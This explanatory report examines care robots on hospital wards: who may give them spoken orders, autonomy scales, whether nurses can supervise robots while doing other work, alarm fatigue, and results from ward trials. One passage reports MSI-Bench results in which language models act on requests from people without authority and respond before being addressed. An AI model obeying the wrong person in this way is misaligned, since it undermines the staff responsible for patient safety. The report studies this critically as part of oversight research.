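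None of these methods checks whether the speaker meant to give an order. While teaching a trainee, Sarah might say, "Then you tell it: PfleKo, lift leg." Her voice, badge and wording are all correct, so the arm starts to move. *Voice-Interactive Surgical Agent for Multimodal Patient Data Control* (2025) describes a related test of a voice system for operating rooms. The developers left the wake-word detector on for an hour and, every four minutes, spoke a command that the system does not support. Such a test can show whether irrelevant talk sets the system off, but not whether the system would reject a valid command from the wrong person or one that a nurse only quoted.

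People change how they speak around a listening robot. *Everything Counts* (2025) analyses a conversation in which two people lowered their voices when they talked to each other near a robot, and one stayed silent while the other addressed it. A nurse who speaks quietly to avoid triggering a robot arm may be harder for her patient to understand.

*MSI-Bench* (Xiong, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can work out whose orders to follow in artificially generated conversations between several people. In some, a person without authority asked for an action that another speaker controlled. Depending on what that other speaker had said, the model had to carry out the request, refuse it or check first. The two models with the best overall results in English, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash, handled 76.0% and 79.2% of these cases fully correctly.

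The same models responded before anyone had addressed them, in 21.5% and 48.2% of the test conversations that checked for this. A wake phrase would probably prevent many of these interruptions. It would not help with the errors about authority, and an error rate above 20% is far too high for a robot that lifts people. A fixed rule about who may start a lift is safer, as long as the robot can identify the speaker.

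### Showing who is in charge

Staff could spot many mix-ups if they could see whose orders the robot was following. Grubert, Dudley and colleagues (2026) propose this in *Extended Reality as a Mediation Layer for Situated Human Control* for a robot much like PfleKoRo, which supports a patient's limb during wound care. Extended reality means displays, such as special glasses, that add computer images to the user's surroundings or replace them. The nurse would see the planned movement next to the patient's body before approving it. The display would also show the care team who the authorised operator is, what that person controls, which approvals are pending and who can override them.

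Grubert and colleagues propose combining several weak clues about who may give the robot orders, including speaker recognition, gaze, position and assigned roles, with an explicit handover of authority. An experienced worker could, for example, hand one step to a trainee and keep the right to approve or interrupt it. They want to avoid both rigid login procedures and dangerous uncertainty about whom the robot should obey.

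These are scenarios and design ideas, and no trial has shown that they work on a ward. If a display still names Sarah after she has left for another patient, her colleagues may wrongly assume that somebody is in charge. An ordinary screen or a coloured light could show the operator's name or role, so staff would not need glasses.

### When someone else steers

The person giving the robot orders may also be in another room. In a laboratory in Oldenburg, researchers had 16 nurses and nursing students work in pairs to wash the back of a 79-kilogram manikin. In the first round, the nurse at the bedside held the manikin on its side with one hand and washed with the other. In the second, she asked her partner over a video link to have a robot arm hold it. The partner chose the contact point with a mouse and previewed the arm's position, and the arm then moved there by itself.

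The bedside nurses' posture improved by an average of 11.93% on a standard scale for physical strain. The left shoulder improved most, but the left elbow's position got worse. The procedure took 4 minutes 39 seconds instead of 2 minutes 29 seconds, mainly because the pair had to agree on the contact point and wait for the arm. All participants were using the system for the first time, so practice would probably shorten the procedure.

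This arrangement solves part of the voice problem, because the bedside nurse's spoken request goes to a colleague who can recognise her voice and ask what she means. But the nurse gives up direct control of the arm. She had to ask her partner to release the manikin, and the arm took about 48 seconds on average to return to its parking position, including the time for the command. A member of the research team stood ready with the emergency stop throughout, so the study does not show how well the nurse could have managed alone.

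Nurses at the bedside complained most often that they could not predict the arm's path, so they did not know where to stand or what to tell a patient as it approached. The preview was on the remote partner's screen. Showing it at the bedside as well would be an obvious improvement.

In home care, the professional may be absent. *Kinesthetic Device vs. Keyboard/Mouse* describes a system in which a relative washes the patient while a nurse remotely moves a camera on a robot arm to examine the skin. Only the relative can intervene by hand, even though the nurse has the expertise.

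For a trial on a working hospital ward, nurses in Helsinki learned in 2023 to steer Välkky, a humanoid robot, from a distance with joysticks and a virtual-reality headset. Nettleton, Brown and colleagues (2024) observed the training and interviewed six of these nurses, two managers and one patient for *Välkky’s voyage on to a hospital ward*. One operator found that the concentration needed for steering distracted from what was happening to the patients. Another could not tell where sounds on the ward came from, because the headset also transmitted the noise of the motors in the robot's head. The person with the controls may therefore notice less about a patient than a colleague walking past.

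Patients could not see who was steering. They accepted the robot Välkky when a nurse walked beside it, but when an engineer without a uniform accompanied it, one patient asked, "Where is the nurse?" Another patient, a man in his eighties, at first found the idea of being fed by the robot repulsive. He became more open to it if a person was steering and he could talk to them during the feeding, which would also let a remote operator hear him refuse.

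The ward also depended on the supplier's team. When the network signal dropped, Välkky slowed down or stopped, and the trainers had to restart it. The developers kept a digital copy of the robot in Britain and could change how it moved overnight. The nurses were impressed by how quickly the team acted on their feedback. But for a robot that lifts patients, such a change matters as much as an order, because the same words may produce a different movement the next morning. If remote access were insecure, outsiders could make similar changes without the agreement of anyone on the ward.

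Bedside staff need a say in what the supplier does to the robot remotely. They could require that no one outside the room move or update the robot's arm while it is holding a patient. After an update, staff should learn what has changed before their first lift, and they should be free to leave the arm switched off until they have tried it without a patient.

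## How much autonomy is acceptable in care work?

When a nurse gives a robot an order such as "lift leg", someone or something still has to decide where the arm holds the leg, how fast it rises and how high it goes. Care staff differ in how much of this they would leave to the robot, and one person may leave more to it in some parts of a task than in others. Scales of autonomy help to distinguish those parts.

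### Ten levels and four stages

The best-known scale comes from the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who developed it in 1978 for remotely operated underwater vehicles. Applied to the leg lift, its ten levels look roughly like this:

| Level | What the machine does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Sarah decides everything and holds the leg herself |
| 2 | Offers all the options | A screen shows every position in which the arm could hold the leg |
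| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The screen shows the best three |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The screen marks one position |
| 5 | Acts if the person approves | The arm waits for a "yes" before it lifts |
| 6 | Acts unless the person objects in time | The arm announces the lift and starts after five seconds |
| 7 | Acts and then always reports | The arm lifts and announces that the leg is up |
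| 8 | Acts and reports if asked | The arm lifts and stays silent unless Sarah asks |
| 9 | Acts and reports if the software considers it necessary | The arm mentions only what its software classes as important |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | The arm lifts when its software sees a need, whatever Sarah says |

Sarah's robot does not fit any single level. She decides on her own that the leg should go up, and the robot's arm then finds where to hold it. To describe such mixtures, Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided a task into four stages in 2000: gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. A machine can have a different level at each stage. The ten levels describe deciding and acting best, so for the first two stages it is more useful to ask who supplies and interprets which information.

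The next table does this for the leg lift and for a delivery robot that brings a patient's medicine in a locked drawer. The levels are approximate.

| Stage | Leg lift | Medicine delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | The camera locates the leg; Sarah knows about the patient's sore hip | Sensors detect walls and people; staff enter the medicine and the room |
| Analysing it | Software calculates where the arm can support the leg; Sarah judges whether the patient can bear the lift | Software calculates position and route; staff check that the medicine suits the patient |
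| Deciding | Sarah decides whether to lift (level 1); the arm chooses the holding point (level 7 or 8) | Staff decide who gets what (level 1); the robot chooses the route (level 8) |
| Acting | The arm lifts and holds (level 7 or 8) | The robot drives (level 8); a nurse gives the medicine (level 1) |

This arm chooses where to hold the leg without asking, but it has no part in deciding whether to lift it. Averaging the two would put the leg lift near level 5, where a robot asks before it acts, and neither decision is made that way. A single number would be even less informative for a robot with both a drawer and an arm. It could choose its route alone, open a cupboard and report this afterwards, and still need a nurse's approval every time it touched a patient.

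Guang-Zhong Yang and colleagues proposed a separate scale for medical robots in 2017, mainly with surgery in mind. At level 0 the robot only follows the user's commands, and at level 1 it guides or supports a movement while the person keeps continuous control. At level 2 it carries out a specific task by itself once a person has started it. At level 3 it works out possible strategies, and a person selects or approves one. At level 4 it makes medical decisions under a doctor's supervision, and at level 5 it works without any human involvement.

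The leg lift and the medicine delivery both belong at level 2, although the lifting robot can break a bone and the delivery robot mostly just blocks people's way. If the robot arm offered Sarah several ways to hold the leg and waited for her to choose, it would move up to level 3. She would have more control over the lift, even though the robot would count as more autonomous.

The scales also leave out where the person is. At level 6, Sarah has five seconds to object, which is enough at the bedside. If she is in the corridor and doesn't hear the announcement, the arm is in effect working at level 7, although it is still set to level 6.

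### What staff want to decide themselves

In *Workers expect basic social skills but limited autonomy from future robots*, Retzer and Niessen (2026) used the ten levels and the four stages to sort the wishes of 20 German-speaking workers. Ten worked in two large care facilities, five in hospitality and five at a firm that builds prototype machines. The interviews took place in late 2024 and lasted about 40 minutes on average.

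Care workers expected the least autonomy. Some wanted the robot to do nothing until it had an order, which the researchers placed at level 1. Another carer wanted the robot to think for itself but added that "when I say something, he has to listen", which is closer to level 5. A manufacturing worker said, "The more autonomous, the better". These differences concerned the first three stages. On acting, care and manufacturing workers mostly agreed on something near level 8, where the robot carries out what a person has decided and reports only if asked.

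This division of labour resembles Sarah's, but level 8 looks too high for hands-on care. One of the strictest carers wanted the robot to report back before it got its next order, and a robot that always reports is at level 7. Only the care workers asked for an alarm function and for a reliable record of everything the robot had done during a shift. If the robot didn't report, though, staff might not open even a perfect record until a patient had been hurt. The researchers assigned the levels afterwards instead of having participants choose them, and their level 8 covers both people who work with sheet metal and people who work with frail residents.

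None of the 20 people had relevant experience working with robots. One of the two care facilities had bought and tested a mobile robot arm but never managed to put it into use.

Hospital nurses in Singapore put more weight on being able to intervene. Tan, Chan and Taye (2026), in *Inpatient Nurses’ Anticipatory Perspectives on Assistive Robots*, interviewed 16 nurses from wards that had seen only demonstrations and small pilots. One nurse said that robots can malfunction and "we as humans should know how to override it and take over". Another expected to have to keep checking the robot for patient safety. The nurses were aged 21 to 32 and mostly early in their careers, so older colleagues who remember other equipment that was meant to save work may be either more or less sceptical.

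Neither scale has a level for the ability to override a robot. A robot that acts alone at level 8 can still hand over control as soon as a nurse intervenes, while one that asks for approval at level 5 can be hard to interrupt once it has started. A hospital therefore needs to ask a supplier both how much the robot does by itself and how a nurse can take over partway through a task.

Taking over the leg lift requires more than a command, because Sarah has to get her hands under a leg that may weigh more than ten kilograms, possibly while holding a dressing in place. She also has to know how to do the lift without the robot. Care workers in Retzer and Niessen's study worried about losing skills, and a nurse who has trained mainly with the arm may have had little practice at handling a heavy leg alone.

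A Dutch study shows how staff can want both an autonomous robot and tight control over it. *User requirements for an emotion-intelligent autonomous care robot in long-term care* (Harmsen, Adam and colleagues, 2026) reports discussions about a planned robot that would recognise a resident's emotions and respond by itself. The participants were 32 care professionals, 14 family caregivers, seven people with intellectual disabilities and four with dementia. Some belonged to the advisory panel of a company that develops care robots, so they may have been more interested in robots than most.

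The care professionals disagreed about whether the robot should step in when a resident becomes distressed. Some thought it could help if its response was simple and calming. One feared it would cause a "shock reaction" in people who need human closeness and make the tension worse. The professionals were clearer about reports, which they would let a robot write but wanted to interpret themselves. This amounts to high autonomy for the robot in gathering information and low autonomy in analysing it.

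Staff also asked for content restrictions, an emergency stop and a way to lock the robot's controls remotely, because agitated residents might press buttons. Each added control can limit what the robot does alone and return some of the mental work to staff, which Harmsen and colleagues call an autonomy paradox.

### Letting a robot earn more autonomy

Harmsen and colleagues suggest graduated autonomy, in which staff can set different levels for different users and raise them as the robot's documented performance justifies it. A manufacturing worker in Retzer and Niessen's study had the same idea, saying that people would always be involved at the beginning and would come to trust the robot after seeing it do well.

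It is hard to decide how much good performance is enough to justify more autonomy. Suppose a ward lets the arm skip some confirmations after 100 lifts without an injury. If each lift injures the patient with probability *p*, the chance of no injuries in *n* lifts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 100 lifts, this chance is still 5% when *p* is about 3%, so 100 lifts without an injury cannot rule out an injury rate of nearly 3% with the usual 95% confidence.

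After 1,000 lifts without an injury, the upper limit on the injury rate falls to about 0.3%. A ward that does ten lifts in each of three daily shifts would need a little over a month to reach 1,000. If the real rate were at that limit, the ward would still have an injury roughly every 11 days. The real rate could be far lower, but the ward would not yet have done enough lifts to show it.

The calculation also assumes that all lifts carry the same risk. A cautious ward would sensibly start with calm patients who can speak, but those lifts would provide little information about patients who resist. A software update that changes the arm's movements would also weaken the evidence. A ward therefore cannot rely on its own trial period to judge the risk of rare and serious harm. It needs results from deliberate tests, including some where the person in the bed moves unexpectedly.

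### Which tasks people would hand over

Participants in the Dutch study strongly opposed robots that feed or bathe people. "I don't want a robot touching me", said one person with dementia, explaining that they already had "lovely ladies" to help with washing. Care professionals also warned that people could choke during a meal.

Nurses seem more willing to let a robot carry weight than to let it take over an act of personal attention, so bodily contact alone does not explain what people reject. PfleKoRo's nurses wanted help with turning patients and holding legs, and some of the nurses in Singapore looked forward to a robot that lifts or turns heavy patients. One of their colleagues, however, said that robots could not replace therapeutic touch, and another found the idea of counselling by a robot "a bit weird". Physical support and personal attention can happen together, for instance when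 a robot arm holds a patient on one side while a nurse washes the patient's back.

Getting patients out of bed was a borderline case in the needs study in Nielsen's dissertation. Of the 14 nurses in its focus groups, five could imagine a robot that only supported such transfers, and seven were critical. The critical nurses' main reason was that a robot cannot respond intuitively to a patient's movements. Better sensors might at least partly overcome that objection, but they would not help a person who does not want to be touched by a robot.

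Tasks that involve no physical contact can also call for low autonomy. Retzer and Niessen cite earlier work in which educational robots get more autonomy than robots that dispense medicine. A robot delivering medicine in a locked drawer can take the wrong corridor without harming the patient, but one that dispenses it can poison someone by selecting the wrong tablets.

People's answers also depend on what they think the alternative is. A relative in the Dutch study said the choice was no longer between a care worker and a robot: "it's a robot or nothing". A patient who would prefer a staff member to hold their leg might still accept the robot arm if the alternative were an hour's wait for a fresh dressing. Acceptance during staff shortages is therefore hard to interpret, because a patient can agree to a robot and still think the hospital should employ more nurses. Nielsen cites surveys in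 which the German public accepted care robots on the condition that they support human care and do not replace it.

### What nurses thought after seeing a robot work

Most of these people were talking about robots they had never seen. But in the Charité test of the RoMi prototype, 30 current or former nursing staff worked with a robot in a laboratory with a nurses' office, two patient rooms and a storeroom. They took turns playing nurse and patient while the robot passed on messages and delivered items and drinks.

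To send items to a patient, the nurse chose a room in a smartphone app, typed a list of the items, put them on the robot's tray and pressed start. The robot then drove by itself at no more than 1.4 kilometres per hour, steering around obstacles or waiting until the path was clear. At the room it signalled its arrival and asked the patient to confirm by voice or touchscreen before the handover. Meanwhile the nurse did paperwork and later checked in the app whether the task was complete.

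The robot was therefore highly autonomous between a few fixed points where a person had to agree. Participants rated the robot highly, with a median of 20 for usability (on a scale from 3 to 21) and 224.5 for intention to use it (on a scale from 0 to 300). But individual intention scores ranged from 0 to 300, so at least one person did not want to use it at all. Intention to use the robot correlated most strongly with how useful people found it (0.74).

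*Nurses’ Evaluation of a Service Robot for Inpatient Care* does not report how much autonomy the participants would have preferred. They tried only one arrangement and ordered by app, so the test supports this way of delivering water but provides little evidence about spoken orders from nurses. The fixed points would also be harder to transfer to a leg lift. A bottle can wait on a tray until Sarah is free. In a leg lift, she could approve the holding point, the height and the lowering, but the leg would already be in the air for the last two approvals.

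The evaluation of PfleKoRo's prototype covered hands-on help, but no participant used the robot. In the survey by Madi and colleagues, 82% of respondents said they would use the arm or agree to its use. The reported shares were 85% among nurses and 75% in each of the other groups. These give about 79% overall, so one of the published figures is probably slightly off.

The respondents also rated a series of statements about ethical concerns. Of all the ratings, 77% rejected the concern and 7% agreed with it. Because these percentages count ratings rather than people, a nurse who rejected nine concerns and was seriously worried about a tenth would still have contributed mostly rejections. Among the nurses, 23% feared that their workload would stay the same or increase, and 19% worried about liability. None of the patients feared injury.

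Unlike the nurses, patients and relatives saw only a video, in which a healthy person played the patient. People with dementia did not take part, although the nurses expected them to be among the most likely to find the robot frightening.

Madi and colleagues describe what the arm did but not whether a spoken order, a button or a member of the team started its movements. They stress that the prototype "does not work independently" and only assists nurses, and they warn against applying their results to robots that work independently. The 82% therefore does not show support for an arm that acts on a spoken order while the nurse is elsewhere. The demonstration also lacked much of what makes a ward difficult, such as a restless patient or a bell ringing next door.

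### Feeling in control and being in control

A nurse who feels that she has no control over a robot may refuse to use it, or watch it so closely that it saves her no time. Developers therefore have good reason to care whether staff feel in control. A nurse may feel entirely in control without giving an order, for example if a robot restocks a cupboard just as she would have done.

A nurse's feeling of control may last only as long as the robot does what she wants. She finds out whether she has any control when she wants something else. In the Charité test, the person playing the nurse sat in the office with the app, while the emergency stop buttons were on the sides of the robot. The high usability ratings therefore don't show that the nurse could reach those buttons quickly. This hardly matters when the robot is bringing a bottle of water, but if a robotic arm were lifting a patient's leg,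 a nurse at the same distance could feel just as comfortable until the patient resisted.

Some design features can make people more comfortable without giving them more control. After seeing PfleKoRo, patients and relatives suggested giving it a name, a human-sounding voice or a personal greeting, and some nurses wanted a friendlier design, perhaps with a face. Nielsen advises caution, citing research in which people felt less responsible for a task the more human-like the robot was. A friendly robot arm might therefore make a nurse more comfortable but less watchful. Tan and colleagues warn of a related danger, automation bias, in which people trust an automated system too much or fail to notice its errors.

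Staff can also have more control than they feel they have. A nurse may carry a reliable remote stop but stand beside the bed for the whole lift because she has never practised using it. Training would probably help her more than a new robot.

An experiment could measure both how much control a nurse feels and how well she can intervene. She would order the arm to lift an actor's leg, rate how much control she felt, and turn to another task. Without warning, the actor would tense the leg or say that it hurt. The researchers would record whether she noticed, how long she took to intervene and whether the leg came down safely. They could repeat the test with the nurse at the bedside and in the corridor. If confident nurses were no faster than doubtful ones, a questionnaire about felt control would be a poor guide to safety. Neither the PfleKoRo evaluation nor the Charité test measured interventions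 of this kind.

Until somebody does, high acceptance is a reason to keep developing and testing a robot, but not to let staff leave the room. In any case, ethicists who call for meaningful human control ask for more than user comfort.

### What acceptable autonomy seems to depend on

No study has systematically varied the conditions for the same robot and compared how much autonomy people accept. But people's answers about different robots in different countries suggest that acceptance depends on bodily contact, whether an error is reversible, the patient's condition and how close staff are.

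Contact matters partly because of the force involved and partly because of what the touch means to the patient. Reversibility explains why a delivery can be almost fully autonomous until the drawer opens. Before then, a robot that enters the wrong room can drive back out. Once the drawer is open, the patient may swallow a tablet, which nobody can undo. A leg lift is only partly reversible, because the arm can usually lower the leg again but this does not undo a torn wound or a broken bone.

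How much autonomy is acceptable for the same movement can depend on the patient's condition. Mr M. can say that his hip hurts, but a patient who is unconscious or has lost feeling in the leg cannot, and someone with dementia may not understand what is holding their leg. The Dutch care professionals doubted that emotion recognition would work in advanced dementia, so software that reads facial expressions could miss distress in some of the patients who most need somebody or something to notice it.

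Nearby staff can offset some of these risks if they are free to act. A cautious ward might combine the conditions as follows.

| Situation | What the robot may do alone | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Water for an alert patient | Drive, wait and offer the bottle | The patient accepts or declines |
| Medicine in a locked drawer | Drive and wait | A nurse opens the drawer, checks the medicine and gives it |
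| Leg lift, alert patient, nurse at the bedside | Find a holding point, lift slowly after approval and hold | The nurse approves the lift and any change; the patient can refuse |
| Leg lift, patient who cannot report pain, nurse at the bedside | Hold the leg still | The nurse approves each movement and watches the patient throughout |
| Leg lift, nurse has to leave | Nothing | The nurse lowers the leg first or hands over to a colleague |

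The last row is stricter than the scales require, since an arm that only holds a leg in place makes few decisions. But a patient can cramp or slide down the bed while the arm does exactly what the nurse ordered. Lowering the leg before she leaves takes Sarah perhaps a minute, plus the time to lift it again when she returns. On a busy shift she will be tempted to skip this step, especially if the arm has never caused a problem.

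## Can staff keep watch on a robot while doing other work?

Suppose Sarah skips that step, leaves the arm holding Mr M.'s leg and goes next door to help another patient. To supervise the arm from there, she has to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, reach the robot or its controls, and take over. Say an alarm sounds 5 seconds after Mr M. starts to cramp. Sarah needs 10 seconds to work out what it means and leave her other patient safely, 17 seconds to walk 20 metres, and 10 seconds to get her hands under the leg. By then Mr M. has waited 42 seconds. A remote control would save her the walk, but she would have to decide what to do without seeing him.

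Noticing and understanding are part of what researchers call situational awareness. *FleetScape* (2026), a paper on supervising drones, divides it into perceiving what matters, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. Sarah can do all three at a glance when she is at the bedside, but from next door she has only the robot's reports. At the bedside, she sees Mr M. grip the mattress, realises that his hip hurts and expects him to pull his leg away.

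Those reports may leave out the most important information. Grubert and colleagues point out that a robot's movement at the bedside can be unacceptable even if it causes no collision. The robot may pass close to the patient's face, block the nurse's access to the wound, approach an injured area or cause pain. Software that checks only for collisions would not flag any of these problems.

### How long can a robot do without attention?

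In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich describe a simple way to estimate how much supervision a robot needs. They start with neglect time, which is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after a person last attended to it. To measure it, they choose an indicator of performance, such as how fast the robot approaches its goal, set a minimum, and time how long the robot stays above it. Interaction time is how long a person then needs to get the robot working properly again. They prefer the term interaction effort, because most of the work is thinking rather than pressing buttons.

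Two results follow from these times:

- The share of a person's time that one robot takes is interaction time / (interaction time + neglect time).
- The number of robots one person can look after, known as fan-out, is the inverse of that share, or neglect time / interaction time + 1.

A robot with a neglect time of 12 minutes and an interaction time of 3 minutes needs a person for 3 minutes in every 15, or 20% of the time. During the other 12 minutes, the person could attend to four more robots for 3 minutes each, so the fan-out is five. A robot that somebody steers continuously has almost no neglect time and a fan-out of about one.

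The formula's figure of five robots per person applies to somebody who does nothing except look after robots. One such robot would take 12 minutes of every hour from Sarah's patients. If her patients leave her only six minutes an hour to spare, she does not have enough time for even one robot.

The formula also assumes that she can come whenever a robot needs her. Suppose she spends 60% of her shift on work that she cannot safely interrupt, such as preparing medicines or helping someone to the toilet. If problems arise at random, 60% of them will occur during that work, however short each intervention is.

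*Reverse to Advance* (2026) shows how far averages can mislead about the number of robots one person can look after. In one of its laboratory tasks, a robot learning to handle objects needed 21 seconds of human help in 2,472 seconds of operation. By the fan-out formula, one person could look after 118 such robots. The paper estimates that ten robots would take between 8.5% and 30.8% of an operator's time, depending on the task. It also notes that these averages give no upper limit for how many robots need help at once or how long they wait, though in a laboratory waiting only delays the work.

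Neglect time is an average. If problems arise at random, on average once every 12 minutes, the chance of one in the first three minutes is still 22%. A leg lift can go from acceptable to dangerous in a second, so Sarah needs to know how soon a problem could injure Mr M., and she can't work that out from the average.

A longer neglect time is not always an improvement. Olsen and Goodrich note that designers can lengthen it simply by slowing the robot down. A slower lift may be gentler, but Sarah would have to stay with it for longer. Interaction time tends to grow with the number of robots, because the person has to remember what each one was doing.

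It also matters how long staff think a robot can work alone. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025), a conference paper, distinguishes this from how long the robot can actually work alone. In the accompanying experiment, the two most common older models overestimated how many robots a person could manage. The more users misjudged how long a robot could work alone, the further the number they managed fell below the number possible. On a ward, Sarah might check every two minutes on a robot arm that could hold safely for ten, and save hardly any time. If the arm needs her after two minutes and she comes back after ten, Mr M. may be hurt.

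### Losing track, trusting too much and tuning out alarms

A person who only monitors a machine can lose track of what it is doing. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026), a survey of research on humanoid robots, cites work by Wong and Seet in which supervising more robots increased workload and could reduce situational awareness, while more automation could encourage complacency. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that switching between tasks leads to more errors and delays. Much of this research concerns operators whose main job is to watch robots. Sarah would have to switch between a patient and the robot, so her conditions are probably worse than theirs.

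The best evidence from nursing concerns software rather than robots. Dane Morey and colleagues at Ohio State University asked 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses to monitor patients remotely and judge how likely each patient was to need urgent care. *Study offers insights on using AI in health care*, a summary by AONL, an American association of nurse leaders, reports that accurate AI predictions improved the participants' performance by 50% to 60%, but that performance plummeted when the prediction was wrong. Morey concludes in Ohio State's *How AI support can go wrong in safety critical settings* that people and AI together have to be able to "cope with a poor-performing AI algorithm".

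A status light on the robot arm could mislead Sarah in the same way. If it stays green while Mr M. is in pain, she may react more slowly than if there were no light. The experiment supports this only indirectly, because nearly all participants were students and they judged data rather than a machine holding a person's leg.

Nurses also differ in how much they trust such systems. *Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts* reports a survey of 239 nurses at a hospital in Timișoara, Romania. About 27% tended to trust AI alerts too much, 32% resisted them and 41% were in between. The more tired nurses were of alerts, the more they intended to override them. The survey measured intentions, and only once, so it does not show what these nurses do on a shift or whether being tired of alerts causes them to intend to override them.

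Checking everything is not a solution, because it takes up the time the technology was supposed to save. Nurses interviewed for *The Double-Edged Sword Effect of AI Application Among Clinical Nurses* described frequent false alarms from oversensitive systems and a constant need to cross-check results. The paper argues that unreliable AI turns nurses from care providers into "algorithmic supervisors".

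An alarm could let a nurse look away from a robot, but hospitals already have too many alarms. Staff can develop alarm fatigue, meaning they hear so many alarms that they respond more slowly or stop responding. *Alarm Fatigue and Missed Nursing Care* cites research finding that between 85% and 99% of alarms in intensive care are false or clinically unimportant. In one survey covered by the review *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, 93% of nurses said that alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms. *Barriers to managing clinical alarms in intensive care units* reports a 2024 survey in São Paulo in which 28 of 33 nurses said that frequent false alarms reduce attention or response, and seven said there were too few nurses to respond.

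Even a good alarm on the robot arm would mostly go off when nothing is wrong, because real problems are rare. Suppose something goes wrong in 5 of every 1,000 lifts, and the alarm catches 95% of these problems but also goes off in 5% of the lifts where nothing is wrong. In 1,000 lifts, it would go off about 55 times, and only about 5 of those would be for real problems. On a ward with 30 lifts a day, that means about three false alarms every two days and a real one about once a week. After a month, staff may well finish what they are doing before they check the robot.

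As with the wake phrase, a less sensitive alarm would produce fewer false alarms but miss more real problems. A picture of the bed on Sarah's phone might let her dismiss a false alarm in seconds, if she has a free hand and the patient agrees to a camera. Research in the intensive care review also found that nurses pay less attention to alarms during visiting hours.

### When the robot needs the staff

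A delivery robot needs staff even when nothing goes wrong, because somebody has to load it, empty it and sometimes clean it. A nurse who tells a robot to take a blood sample to the laboratory avoids the walk, but a colleague there has to unload the sample.

Siwek and Świetlicka (2026), in *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help*, simulated how these small jobs affect the staff who do them. They replayed 33,079 recorded transport requests from the University Medical Center Freiburg in Germany, an average of 360 a day, with two robots and a team of human transporters. In the model, loading takes 1 to 2.5 minutes and handing over takes 0.8 to 1.5. Coordinating with the robot adds about 2 minutes, and cleaning it after it has carried specimens or instruments takes staff another 2. In 2% of missions, the robot has a fault that takes 12 minutes on average to fix.

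For each request, dispatch software decides whether to send a person or a robot. The main version, the support-aware rule, predicts how much loading and unloading will occupy staff and picks the option that should cause the least delay overall. Siwek and Świetlicka compared this rule with human transport alone and with a version that sends out about as many robots at random. They later added a condition to the support-aware rule that a robot may set off only if workers are free to load and receive it.

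| | People only | Robots at random | Support-aware rule | Same rule, only if staff are free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot missions per day | 0 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Calls to staff per day | 0 | 6.7 | 6.5 | 3.6 |
| Missions started with no transporter idle | – | 18% | 46% | 21% |
| Time robots wait for staff per day (minutes) | 0 | 36.2 | 36.1 | 15.5 |
| Staff time saved per day (minutes) | 0 | 14.2 | 11.9 | 6.5 |
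| Average weighted delay per request (minutes) | 0.968 | 1.121 | 1.081 | 0.994 |

Delay means minutes past the deadline, and each minute counts four times for urgent specimens. The row about idle transporters covers only the two staffing arrangements in which transporters do some or all of the robot's support work. In a third arrangement, a worker stationed at each location does this work.

Under the support-aware rule, 46% of missions began when every transporter was busy, compared with 18% under random assignment. The software used robots when too many requests were waiting, which was also when nobody had time to load or empty them. Robots under this rule waited an average of 6.3 minutes for each worker to arrive. Where transporters supported the robots, more than half of the robots' deliveries were late, compared with about 5% of all requests.

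The extra condition cut calls to staff from 6.5 to 3.6 a day and reduced delays. But it did so mainly by lowering the share of all requests given to robots from 0.74% to 0.40%, and it also nearly halved the staff time saved. Some missions still started when no transporter was free, because the software sometimes used information that was ten minutes old.

People working without robots had the lowest average delay. It was only about seven weighted seconds per request shorter than under the support-aware rule, and the difference arose only in scenarios where staff were unavailable 80% of the time. Siwek and Świetlicka found no detectable difference when staff were unavailable 40% of the time or less. In a few scenarios where workers were stationed where the robots arrived, the robots did better than people alone.

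The staff time saved can overstate how much robots help. When transporters did all the support work, the support-aware rule saved them almost five minutes a day, but they had to put off just as many of their other duties as without robots, because the calls came when those duties were due. A hospital that counts only minutes saved could therefore report an improvement that its staff do not notice. The simulated robots also saved only about five minutes per mission, far less than the nearly 40 minutes per delivery implied by Moscow's figures.

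Only the requests and routes come from the real hospital. Siwek and Świetlicka had to assume the service times, the deadlines, the number of staff and what each request was for. In their model, every worker answers every call, and staff become unavailable in regular half-hour cycles. On a real ward, an emergency can occupy several people at once. The 46% therefore describes their model rather than any hospital, though the reason behind it probably applies more widely. It held when they halved the share of urgent requests.

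In the simulation, the gap between the support-aware rule and human transport halved when the robot could leave its load in a receptacle at the destination without anyone there. This suggests that receptacles are a better remedy than cleverer software. Siwek and Świetlicka also propose announcing a robot before it arrives, limiting the calls each worker gets per hour and letting staff postpone or decline a call.

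### What happened on real wards

Trials in everyday care are rare even for software. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, a review of AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, found 13 reports that met its criteria, only two of which tested a system in nurses' live work. Three robot trials show what staff did and did not notice when a machine worked near them.

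In Singapore, the humanoid robot Florence drove itself through a general medical ward, identified patients by their faces, measured vital signs and delivered medicine and small items. In *An Assessment of an Inpatient Robotic Nurse Assistant*, Lim, Tan and colleagues (2024) had 67 patients each try it once under supervision between October 2021 and July 2022. The team analysed 390 videos, surveyed 53 of the patients and held three group discussions with 11 nurses.

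One nurse deliberately stepped in front of Florence to see whether it might cause an accident. She said it "suddenly" braked "and toppled a bit", and that nurses walk fast and come out of cubicles without warning. The robot was right to stop, but the stop created a hazard for anyone standing next to it, which a colleague watching from the nurses' station could hardly have prevented.

Another nurse said that, even without a malfunction, Florence stood so far from the bed that a patient at risk of falling could fall while reaching for it. In the videos, the finger sensor did not fit properly for 60% of patients, because they placed their finger wrongly or had trouble leaning forward. The robot might register only a failed measurement where a nurse in the room would see a frail patient leaning out of bed. The trial excluded patients with physical or cognitive impairments, so it did not test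 the robot with those most likely to fall.

Some nevertheless hoped that Florence would let them turn their attention to other tasks. One nurse said that staff could "really focus on work" if they knew the robot was watching the patients. Half of the patients trusted it to do its tasks without a nurse stepping in. A single supervised trial gave neither nurses nor patients much basis for that trust.

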